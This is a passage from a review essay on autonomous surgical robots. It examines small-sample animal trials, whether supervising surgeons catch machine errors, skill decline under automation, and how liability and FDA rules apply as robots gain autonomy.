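The simulations also showed that a common test of such robots can be misleading. Engineers often check a learned system by measuring how closely it reproduces recordings that it hasn't seen. As Yee and colleagues retrained more of the network that processes the images, the system's error on this test fell, but the share of simulated operations in which the instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. A robot can get better at imitating a surgeon's recorded movements while getting worse at operating, because its own small errors lead it into situations that the recordings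 don't contain.

In the live operations, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed control to the software. The surgeon also pressed a key to choose which phase the software carried out: approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot finished the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under software control | 34 s | 17 s | 15 s | None |
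| Time cutting with electric current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest strain at the entry port | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |
| Survived seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the successful cases, the instruments went from the first approach to the finished cut without the surgeon touching them. In the fourth rabbit, the handover left one robot arm in an awkward position. A safety check stopped the arm before the software could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. While the software was in control, the strain at the port stayed far below 5 mm, the level at which the system would have stopped. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was controlling the arms remotely.

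In this experiment, the surgeon made the decisions and the robot did the cutting. The team had originally planned for software to recognise the phase of the operation from the camera image, but the software they built agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time in the rabbits, no better than guessing among four phases. The robot could therefore make the cut, but the software couldn't reliably identify when to make it. Yee and colleagues did not compare the robot with a surgeon or measure the surgeon's workload, and software controlled the instruments for only 66 seconds in total.

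Other recent work in living animals covers smaller or less risky tasks. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which robots trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. Gao and colleagues' system kept a camera on target throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs, while surgeons did the operating. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control in Low Grade Splenic Trauma* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that finds blood with a camera, sucks it away and seals the wound in the spleen. The result shows that this is feasible, but the system is still far from use on a bleeding patient in an operating room. In the humanoid gallbladder operations that Liang and colleagues did in pigs, a surgeon controlled every movement, so they were not tests of autonomy.

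In 2016 Peter Kim, a surgeon who helped lead the STAR project, hoped that with the right partner, some or all of the technology could reach patients within two years. According to a May 2026 review cited in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026), the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery are still confined to animals and to organs outside the body.

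### What a handful of successes proves

Kim's robot succeeded in all eight attempts. A robot that succeeded only half the time would do that in one of every 256 sets of eight trials, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But a robot that failed one time in ten would still pass all eight trials 43% of the time.

Statisticians turn this into an upper bound. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

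(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The results from the eight gallbladders are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. But someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would now estimate it at about one in ten.

Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't lower the upper bound on the failure rate of a whole operation. Eight operations of 17 tasks make 136 successes in a row, which puts the bound for a single task at about 2.2%. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do, and a 2.2% failure rate per task brings the bound for the whole operation back to 31%.

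The same method applies to the tests in live animals. In the table, a failure for STAR means that the animal died within the observation period. For the other two, it means that a person had to finish the robot's part. Both definitions are lenient. For example, two of STAR's joins leaked easily but were not counted as failures.

| Test | Trials | Failures | The true failure rate could be as high as |
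|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, live pigs, 2016 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| STAR, live pigs, 2022 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| SRT-H, gallbladders outside the body | 8 | 0 | 31% |
| Appendix removal, live rabbits | 4 | 1 | 75% |

The accepted rates of serious failure in surgery are much lower. The next table lists some from records of practice, along with a widely quoted estimate that surgeons injure the main bile duct in about 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. The last column gives the number of consecutive successes a robot would need to bring the 95% bound down to the rate in that row.

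| Benchmark | Rate | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among patients of the top-rated gastric bypass surgeons | 5.2% | 57 |
| Lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery | 2% | 149 |
| Injury to the main bile duct in gallbladder removal | 0.3% | 998 |
| Deaths among patients of the top-rated bypass surgeons | 0.05% | 5,990 |

These benchmarks measure harm to patients, but most of the robots' failures would only require a surgeon to take over. A robot that needs this help in one operation out of ten might still be safe if the surgeon always notices in time. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the robot will later be used on. Results from eight gallbladders with normal anatomy, no blood flow and no movement from breathing cannot be used to set an upper limit on how often the robot would fail in a patient with an inflamed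 gallbladder and a misplaced artery.

Animal experiments are unlikely to supply a thousand operations, let alone six thousand. Simulation can provide some evidence, but simulated failure rates don't directly predict real ones. In the rabbit study, port violations occurred in 19% of simulated runs for a design that then had none in real tissue. That many operations would have to be done on patients, with a surgeon ready to take over, and the patients' safety would depend on that surgeon.

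## Experiments on whether surgeons catch a machine's errors

A surgeon who is ready to take over from a robot can protect the patient only by noticing the robot's mistake in time to stop it. Claim 4 is that supervising clinicians do this. Researchers have tested this most directly with suggestions on a screen. Errors in these suggestions should be among the easiest to catch, because the clinician has time to think and nothing has yet touched the patient.

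### Accepting a wrong cutting line

Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, overlaid with mock-ups of AI guides showing where to cut. STITCHES reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong guides (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones, and judged 65.4% of all guides correctly.

Those percentages imply about 160 judgments of correct guides, so roughly 31% of the guides were wrong. A surgeon who accepted every guide without looking would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who looked. Those surgeons could tell correct guides from wrong ones to some extent, since they accepted correct guides 16 percentage points more often, but they also rejected many correct guides.

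A high acceptance rate doesn't prove automation bias, because a surgeon who can't tell from a single picture where the cut belongs may accept a wrong guide without deferring to the machine. Finding the right place is hard even without AI. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons working unaided correctly identified two gallbladder landmarks only 64% and 62% of the time. They were five or six years out of medical school, and the typical trainee had done more than 60 gallbladder removals. Trainees with AI guidance did better. Training in anatomy would help surgeons who approve a wrong cut because they can't identify the right place, but not those who approve it because they defer to the machine.

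Still frames also make the task unrealistic. In an operation, a surgeon can pull on the tissue, change the camera angle and watch which parts move together, which helps to expose a wrong guide. But surgeons also face fatigue and time pressure when they operate, and a real system's mistakes may look more plausible than a mock-up's. The experiment shows that surgeons can approve many wrong suggestions, but not how many they would approve during an operation.

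Even so, the rates can go into the formula for the error that remains under supervision. The earlier example assumed a machine that is wrong 5% of the time and a surgeon who is wrong 10% of the time. With *c*, the share of wrong actions the surgeon catches, at 0.394 and *a*, the share of right actions the surgeon accepts, at 0.769, the result is

R = 0.05 × 0.606 + 0.10 × (0.05 × 0.394 + 0.95 × 0.231) ≈ 0.054

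| In 4,000 actions | Attentive surgeon in the earlier example | Surgeon with the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions by the machine | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong actions that the surgeon accepts | 40 | 121 |
| Right actions that the surgeon rejects needlessly | 190 | 878 |
| Steps that the surgeon does by hand | 350 | 957 |
| Mistakes in those steps | 35 | 96 |
| Mistakes that reach the patient | 75 | 217 |
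| Error rate | 1.9% | 5.4% |

The supervised machine has a slightly higher error rate than the machine alone (5%) and a lower one than the surgeon alone (10%). With these rates, supervision produces fewer errors than either alone only if the machine is wrong between about 6% and 12% of the time. For the attentive surgeon, that range is 0.7% to about 35%.

This is only an illustration, because the 5% and 10% are invented and the other two rates come from pictures. With only 71 answers, the true acceptance rate for wrong guides could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%, which would put the remaining error between 4.9% and 5.9%. That error could therefore be higher or lower than the machine's alone. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 5.4% and the attentive surgeon's 1.9%.

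### When clinicians defer

Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

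| Share of mammograms rated correctly | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms with bad advice. This supports the earlier worry that the inexperienced doctors whom robots are meant to help would be the weakest supervisors. The comparison mixes two effects, though, since good advice may partly explain the readers' accuracy in the first column.

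Having people judge alone first helps separate the errors caused by a machine's advice from those they would have made anyway. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, once on their own and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct judgment after receiving wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar figure of 6% for a computerised diagnostic system. These rates are not comparable with the surgeons' 60.6%, because they count only correct judgments that people abandoned, while the surgeons' figure is the share of wrong guides accepted for any reason.

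Time pressure didn't make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make their errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor sign that the supervision is working. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload and complex tasks among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Surgical complications combine time pressure, heavy workload and complex tasks.

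Surgeons can also approve reasoning because it sounds right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 difficult heart-surgery cases. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and newly granted it in 2.59%, so they had first been too generous about three times as often as too harsh. The models scored 0.920 out of 1 on understanding the cases but only 0.507 on patient safety. Surgeons may trust an answer's treatment advice more than they should because the answer shows a good grasp of the case. The spoken-style instructions of Krieger's robot could have the same effect.

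Surgeons do better at spotting damage that has already happened. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real injuries and recorded any that they saw. On one of the videos, shown unaltered, 84.6% of those with an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery recognised the injury. The rest missed it even though they were looking for injuries and had nothing else to do. Spotting an injury also comes later than spotting a bad plan, and by then the surgeon can only repair the harm.

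The same experiment tested whether an AI overlay that highlights anatomy would help surgeons recognise the injury. On that video, surgeons with the overlay recognised it 6.7 percentage points more often, but the margin of error ran from 7.4 points worse to 20.8 points better. Surgeons without the certificate did better with the overlay, while certified surgeons did worse, at 70.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The overlay didn't increase false alarms. The people most likely to supervise a robot may gain the least from this kind of help.

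### Taking over from a moving robot

A surgeon has time to reject a guide drawn on a still picture, but taking over from a moving robot requires a handover. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* divides this into steps in which the robot has to recognise that something is wrong, ask the surgeon to take over and give up control safely. If the surgeon starts the handover, the robot has to yield with as little delay as possible. Teams that automate surgical subtasks rarely assess these steps, whereas researchers on self-driving cars test the human-machine interface much more often. Such testing matters because handover can fail for purely mechanical reasons, as it did in one of Yee's four rabbits.

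The closest experiment on people used a surgical console to drive a simulated car. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, fixed a steering wheel to the hand controllers of a da Vinci Research Kit and linked it to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded, and they had to take over. In two of the four scenarios a pedestrian had stepped into the road three seconds ahead of the car, and in the other two the alarm was false.

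Takeover time had no significant link to collisions. The drivers took an average of 2.82 seconds to take control when they then collided with something and 2.7 seconds when they didn't. Their knowledge of the scene seemed to matter more. In the last two scenarios, drivers who could answer more questions about the road, the traffic and the cause of the alarm had fewer collisions, with correlations of about −0.6. Over all four scenarios, the link was weak and just missed significance. Ordinary driving experience made no difference to awareness, takeover time or collisions.

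This test is weak evidence about surgery for several reasons. The drivers were mostly in their twenties and early thirties, none was tested as a surgeon, and they were deliberately looking away, which a supervising surgeon is not supposed to do. Levendovics and colleagues propose adding a group that watches the road throughout. The order of the scenarios also let the drivers learn what to expect at the same spot on the map. Still, the result agrees with Endsley and Kiris's findings on lost awareness.

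A surgeon's reaction time matters more when the instrument moves faster. In 2.7 seconds, a tip travelling at 20 mm per second covers 54 mm, but one travelling at 0.3 mm per second, the speed of the teleoperated eye instrument, covers only 0.8 mm. A surgeon with hands already on the controls would react faster than someone putting down a phone. Even so, running an autonomous robot slowly, as Krieger's team did, provides safety that would otherwise require better supervision. In the eye, however, even 0.8 mm is several times the thickness of the retina.

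Trust affects when people step in as well as how fast. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people remotely supervised a robot as it navigated four scenarios, each with a point where it would fail. Novices reacted to obvious cues, such as the robot stalling near a wall, and intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. Experienced users knew how the robot usually behaved and gave it time to solve the problem, so they stepped in closer to the point of failure.

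Waiting longer to interrupt a robot avoids needless interruptions when it is searching for a path, but it could be dangerous in surgery, where there may be no second chance to stop a robot from cutting the wrong duct. The formula reflects this trade-off, since supervisors who wait longer accept more of the machine's right actions and may catch fewer of its wrong ones. The mammogram experiment is also less reassuring because, although expertise in reading images protected people against bad advice, familiarity with a particular robot made people slower to interrupt it. A senior surgeon who had used the same robot for years would have both the expertise and the familiarity.

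Using the rates from the gallbladder pictures, the remaining error would rise from 5.4% to 7.8% if taking over also doubled the surgeon's own error rate, from 10% to 20%. The driving experiment doesn't show how large the increase would be for surgeons, but it gives some reason to expect one when the surgeon hasn't followed the case closely.

### Skill after working with a machine

Some clinical evidence supports Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

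Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers had expected this experience to protect them. The Hospitalist reported that the researchers saw the fall as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior" because it was large and occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors.

The study's design leaves room for other explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, classes the study as observational, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from earlier patients. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. Part of that could be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually good first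 period will tend to have a lower rate in the next one even if its doctors haven't changed.

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said some people would accept a fall in doctors' unaided performance because AI still finds more cancers overall. The same expert warned that an AI with its own systematic mistakes could repeat them on a massive scale if the people overseeing it had stopped making an effort. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials suggested AI would raise detection, but more recent studies of routine practice have cast doubt on that gain.

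Okumura and colleagues followed doctors using the same kind of software over a longer period and found that detection did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called their result "a reassuring signal". Their study was also observational, so the two findings may differ because of the hospitals, the software or how often doctors used it, and neither design can separate these causes.

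The Polish result is relevant to claim 4 because looking for polyps is closer to supervising than to operating by hand. A surgeon who stops searching the picture because software usually does it will notice fewer of the software's misses. The study is weaker evidence about manual skill, since the doctors still steered the endoscope themselves.

Trainees risk never acquiring the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes removing the guidance to see whether performance persists. In a similar test, 21 medical students learned to drill infected bone from behind the ear, practising on artificial skulls over five sessions. Ten drilled by hand and eleven used a drill that stopped automatically near nerves and blood vessels. All of them then drilled by hand. No one injured a protected structure, and practice with the automatic stop had no significant effect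 on what they had learned. The group was small, though, and the stop took over only one part of the task, whereas a robot that did all the drilling would leave students much less to practise.

### What helps a supervisor

Automatic stops have the best experimental support. In an earlier experiment with the same drill, 14 medical students and recent graduates each did the operation once by hand and once with the stop. Before the operation, an expert marked the danger zones on a scan of the skull. Cameras tracked the drill, and the system switched it off when it reached the edge of the permitted area.

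| Average | By hand | With the automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Time | 64 min | 100 min |
| Workload, out of 20 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Time to react to a tone | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Questions about the anatomy answered correctly, of 3 | 1.64 | 1.0 |

All three injuries were tears in a large vein, which would have had severe consequences in a patient. With only three injuries, there would be a one in eight chance of all of them happening in the manual operations even if the stop made no difference. A senior surgeon who didn't know which method had been used also judged complications less likely after the assisted operations, and the participants' heart rates rose less during them.

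The drill also stopped when the cameras lost sight of it, and users had to look up from the microscope to find out why. These false alarms probably explain the frustration, the extra half hour and the slower reactions. They may also explain why users knew less about the anatomy, although inexperience could have contributed. Seven experienced surgeons who later tried the system did better work with it and had less physical strain, but they again took longer and reported a higher workload.

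Eighteen surgeons compared the automatic stop with a system that only gave the distance to the danger zone, and with no assistance. The distance information improved safety and reduced strain as much as the automatic stop did, with less delay, less reported workload and less loss of awareness. A good warning seems to be enough for a surgeon who is holding the drill. A surgeon watching an autonomous robot would have to notice the warning and then react, so the case for stopping the robot first is stronger.

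These stops relied on a fixed map of the skull, so they would be harder to build for soft tissue.

Forced confirmation, in which the machine can't act until the surgeon approves, has much weaker support. Surgeons in the gallbladder experiment were asked to judge each guide explicitly, and they accepted most of the wrong ones. STAR's operator approved every stitch in the live pigs, and two of the pigs still ended up with weak joins. There was no comparison group without approval, so nobody can tell how many worse stitches the operator prevented. Having clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the machine's might work better, because they would have something to compare it with. But Aubreville's pathologists had made their own estimates earlier and still sometimes abandoned correct ones, so this safeguard would be partial at best.

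Confidence displays are meant to show supervisors when to check more carefully. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* recommends showing the AI's uncertainty as a possible remedy, along with explaining its reasoning, stressing that the human is accountable and training users on when it is reliable. But a display could backfire. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability given to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. A display that showed high confidence in a wrong answer would also steer the surgeon's attention away from the case that needs it.

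A robot can instead request help when its uncertainty is high. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests this on a da Vinci Research Kit handling soft tissue, with real people ready to intervene. Earlier tests had mostly used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors. With this method, the surgeon no longer has to monitor continuously and guess what the robot will do next. But the robot won't request help with errors it makes when its uncertainty is low, and a surgeon who has come to wait for requests is less likely to catch them. Frequent unnecessary requests could also frustrate surgeons, as the drill's false alarms did.

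In bench tests of surgical tasks, *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that a robot could make a simple horizontal incision with minimal supervision, while harder tasks went better, but took longer, when the person was more involved. This is a reason to keep the surgeon involved in the difficult parts of an operation, which Yang, Kang and colleagues would most like to automate.

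Bainbridge recommended planned manual practice, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, which apparently didn't prevent the decline in their unaided performance. However, those cases weren't organised as practice, with feedback on what the doctor had missed. Practice at taking over looks more promising. Over four scenarios, the drivers at the da Vinci console became more aware of their surroundings and had fewer collisions towards the end, although they took control no faster. Surgeons would need to practise on failures they couldn't predict, since drivers who had met the same pedestrian twice had some idea of where to look.

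## Accountability in law, regulation and public opinion

However well surgeons learn to supervise, some of a robot's errors will reach patients. Claim 5 is that the clinician stays accountable when this happens. "Accountable" can mean several things, and *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous robotic surgery* (O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, 2019) separates them into accountability, liability and culpability. Roughly, these mean having to explain what happened, having to pay for it and deserving punishment for it. A surgeon who supervises a robot can easily be accountable and liable without having had enough control to be culpable.

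### Who answers today

In the United States, an injured patient can sue the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer, and has to prove something different about each.

| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | Example in robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Care below the standard of a competent colleague, which caused the injury | Cutting a duct without identifying it |
| Hospital | Fault by an employee, or carelessness by the hospital itself | Letting an untrained surgeon use the robot |
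| Manufacturer | A defect in the robot's design or production, or a missing warning | An arm that moves without a command |

With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon is usually the easiest party to connect to a patient's injury, because the robot repeats the surgeon's movements. To win a case against the manufacturer, the patient has to show that the robot did something other than repeat those movements or that the company left out a warning. American manufacturers generally owe that warning to the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor chooses the treatment and explains its risks.

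*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, decided by the Supreme Court of Washington State in 2017, shows how responsibility for one operation can involve the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. In 2008 a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove an obese man's prostate, operating with it for the first time without an experienced colleague overseeing. Intuitive, which makes the robot, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and avoid obese patients. The patient suffered serious complications. A jury found for Intuitive, but the court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jurors that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The court reasoned that the hospital buys the robot and decides who may use it. The surgeon performed the operation, but the hospital had allowed it and depended partly on the manufacturer to know how much training was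 enough.

Care providers are also liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson described a "standoff" between hospitals and AI developers over who will be responsible for agents, programs that act with some independence. The American Medical Association wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, which will often not be the doctor.

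A few companies may be starting to accept part of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. However, renewing a prescription is very different from cutting tissue, and Anderson's account does not cover surgical robots.

### What changes as the robot does more

The three defendants stay the same at every level of autonomy, but the facts that a court needs become harder to establish.

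| Arrangement | Who produces the movement | What becomes harder to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Surgeon | Little, unless the robot malfunctioned |
| Shared control | Surgeon and robot together | Whose part of the movement caused the injury |
| The robot performs a step that the surgeon starts | Robot | Whether the surgeon could have stopped it in time |
| The robot proposes a plan and the surgeon approves it | Robot | Whether the surgeon could have known that the plan was wrong |
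| The robot chooses the plan and carries it out | Robot | Whether any clinician made the decision at all |

Shared control can produce injuries that neither the surgeon nor the software would have caused alone. In the earlier example of blending, the average of two safe commands drove the instrument into a blood vessel. The surgeon could reasonably blame the software, and the manufacturer could reply that the surgeon should have felt the resistance and let go. The designer's decision to weight the two commands equally looks like the cause, but the patient would need an engineer and access to the software to prove it.

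When the robot performs a whole step, a plaintiff's lawyer can ask why the surgeon didn't press stop. But a fast instrument can travel centimetres before even an alert surgeon reacts, so a surgeon who loses such a case may be held liable for harm caused by the speed the manufacturer chose.

A surgeon who approves a wrong cutting line may not be legally negligent. Negligence means doing worse than a competent colleague would have done, and competent colleagues may often approve wrong lines too. In the gallbladder experiment, surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong guides. A court can decide that a whole profession has been careless, but in medicine American courts usually give great weight to what other doctors do. If the surgeon was not negligent, the patient would have to sue the manufacturer, which could reply that its product only made a suggestion. An injured patient could therefore fail to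 win compensation from either, because the surgeon met the standard of care and no one can prove that the robot was defective.

Records could help assign responsibility, because a robot that logs its own commands and the surgeon's can show whether the robot or the surgeon made each movement, and when. Handheld instruments could never provide such a record. But a log of the surgeon's approval would show only that the surgeon pressed a button, and might make the approval look more deliberate than it was. The manufacturer will also understand the log better than the patient's lawyers.

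At the highest levels of autonomy, the division between regulating devices and regulating doctors also breaks down. Yang, Cambias and colleagues, who drew up the 0-to-5 scale, pointed out in 2017 that a robot making medical decisions is practising medicine as well as being a device. The FDA regulates devices, while state boards license doctors and can revoke their licences but have no power to discipline a robot.

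### Responsible supervisor or scapegoat

There are good reasons to keep a clinician responsible. The patient has met the surgeon and agreed to the operation with them, and deserves an explanation from someone who was there. A surgeon who will have to answer for an injury has more reason to watch closely. Hospitals also need somebody with the authority to stop the robot without first consulting its manufacturer.

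*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for people to have real responsibility for what an autonomous system does. The system must respond to the facts and reasons that matter to the people in charge, so a surgical robot should stop or change course when something appears that would make the surgeon do so. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised their own responsibility for it.

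Krieger's gallbladder robot would have difficulty meeting the first condition. It could clip the "left tube" without knowing whether the tube was an artery, so it could not respond to the fact a surgeon cares about most. Its plain-language announcements help with the second condition, because the surgeon can at least follow what it is about to do. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) argues that the right kind of control depends on the level of autonomy and on the setting, including whether the tissue is rigid or soft. For example, approving a milling plan for bone gives a surgeon more control over the result than approving a stitching plan for bowel, because bowel moves.

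The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control and so protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She draws on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators misread a confusing control room, and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the startled crew stalled the aircraft. Public accounts of both accidents focused more on human error than on the design that had put people in that position.

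The case of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car resembles supervised surgery more closely. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but that its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at a phone. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

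That case supports Elish only in part. The driver had looked away, and a supervisor who does that deserves some blame. But the distribution of blame fits the idea of a crumple zone, because prosecutors charged only the driver, whom the company had put there to catch its software's mistakes, a job that Bainbridge's work suggests people do badly.

If supervisors were held responsible for everything they approved, they would be blamed for 121 of the machine's errors in 4,000 actions, based on the acceptance rates from the gallbladder experiment and the invented error rates used earlier. An attentive colleague would also have missed a third of those errors.

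A different worry is that nobody will be responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. When a machine learns from experience, the manufacturer and the user may both be unable to predict a particular action, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible for it. Both worries can apply to the same robot, because the person nearest to it may be blamed even when nobody can fairly be held responsible for its behaviour.

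Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the responsibility gap does not exist, because our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases. A simpler reply is that someone decided to build the robot, someone decided it was ready, and a hospital decided to use it on patients. They cannot predict each movement, but they can know that the robot will sometimes fail and about how often. This reply works well when the failure rate is known. It works less well for a robot with only eight successful operations, although whoever released it on that evidence would have to answer for that decision.

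The other option is to compensate patients without assigning blame. Under New Zealand's no-fault scheme, which dates from 1974, patients can receive compensation for a treatment injury without proving negligence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues for such schemes where AI is involved. Patients no longer lose out because fault is hard to establish, and the surgeon no longer has to be the defendant. However, paying from a common fund gives the manufacturer less reason to fix the robot, unless the fund charges companies according to the harm their products cause.

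Claim 5 therefore accurately describes the law in most American cases today. Whether it is also fair depends on claim 4, because it is fair to hold a surgeon responsible only for errors that a competent supervisor could have caught.

### American device rules

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and Agler's slides summarise the routes to market. Most moderate-risk (Class II) devices go through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no comparable device exists, the De Novo route creates a new device type, which later manufacturers can use for comparison. High-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials.

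FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) states that console robots are in Class II. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, the da Vinci started in Class III and later moved to a lower class. Agler warned manufacturers that adding autonomy may change a device's classification, so that a Class II device might require premarket approval, and advised them to talk to the FDA early.

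The wording of existing device types helps explain why. One FDA type, for console robots that operate on the torso, specifies instruments "controlled by a qualified surgeon". A robot that places its own stitches doesn't fit that description well, so its manufacturer could have trouble claiming equivalence. But autonomy doesn't automatically put a robot in a stricter class. The AquaBeam, which cuts prostate tissue by itself, reached the market through the De Novo route in 2017, and the TSolution One received 510(k) clearance for knee replacement in 2019.

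The class also affects whom a patient can sue. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court left state-law claims over a device's safety largely open for devices cleared through a 510(k). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law bars most such claims for devices with premarket approval, unless the company broke the federal requirements. The law is less settled for De Novo devices. If autonomy moved a surgical robot into Class III, patients would have better evidence that the robot was safe but fewer ways to sue the manufacturer if the robot failed. The surgeon and the hospital would have no such protection. Stricter regulation could therefore push liability toward clinicians as their control shrinks, which is close to what Elish describes.

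### The September 2026 draft guidance

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026, according to its log, *CDRH New* (2026). Guidance describes what the agency expects in a submission but, unlike a regulation, doesn't bind manufacturers. The draft appears to be the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, although the first robotic operation in the United States took place in 1992, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) by Medmarc, which insures device companies.

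The FDA's 50-page draft guidance for surgical robots covers system stability, latency (delay), control of the instruments' motion and position, the camera picture, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). By including delay and training, the FDA treats the operator's performance as depending partly on the product. That helps a surgeon who makes a mistake on a console with a long delay after a short course, because the manufacturer will have had to tell the agency about both the delay and the training.

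The draft applies to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots, though the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot counts as remotely operated if its console is outside the operating room, even in the next room. The draft also excludes catheter robots, including those for the stroke treatment that Yang, Kang and colleagues want to automate.

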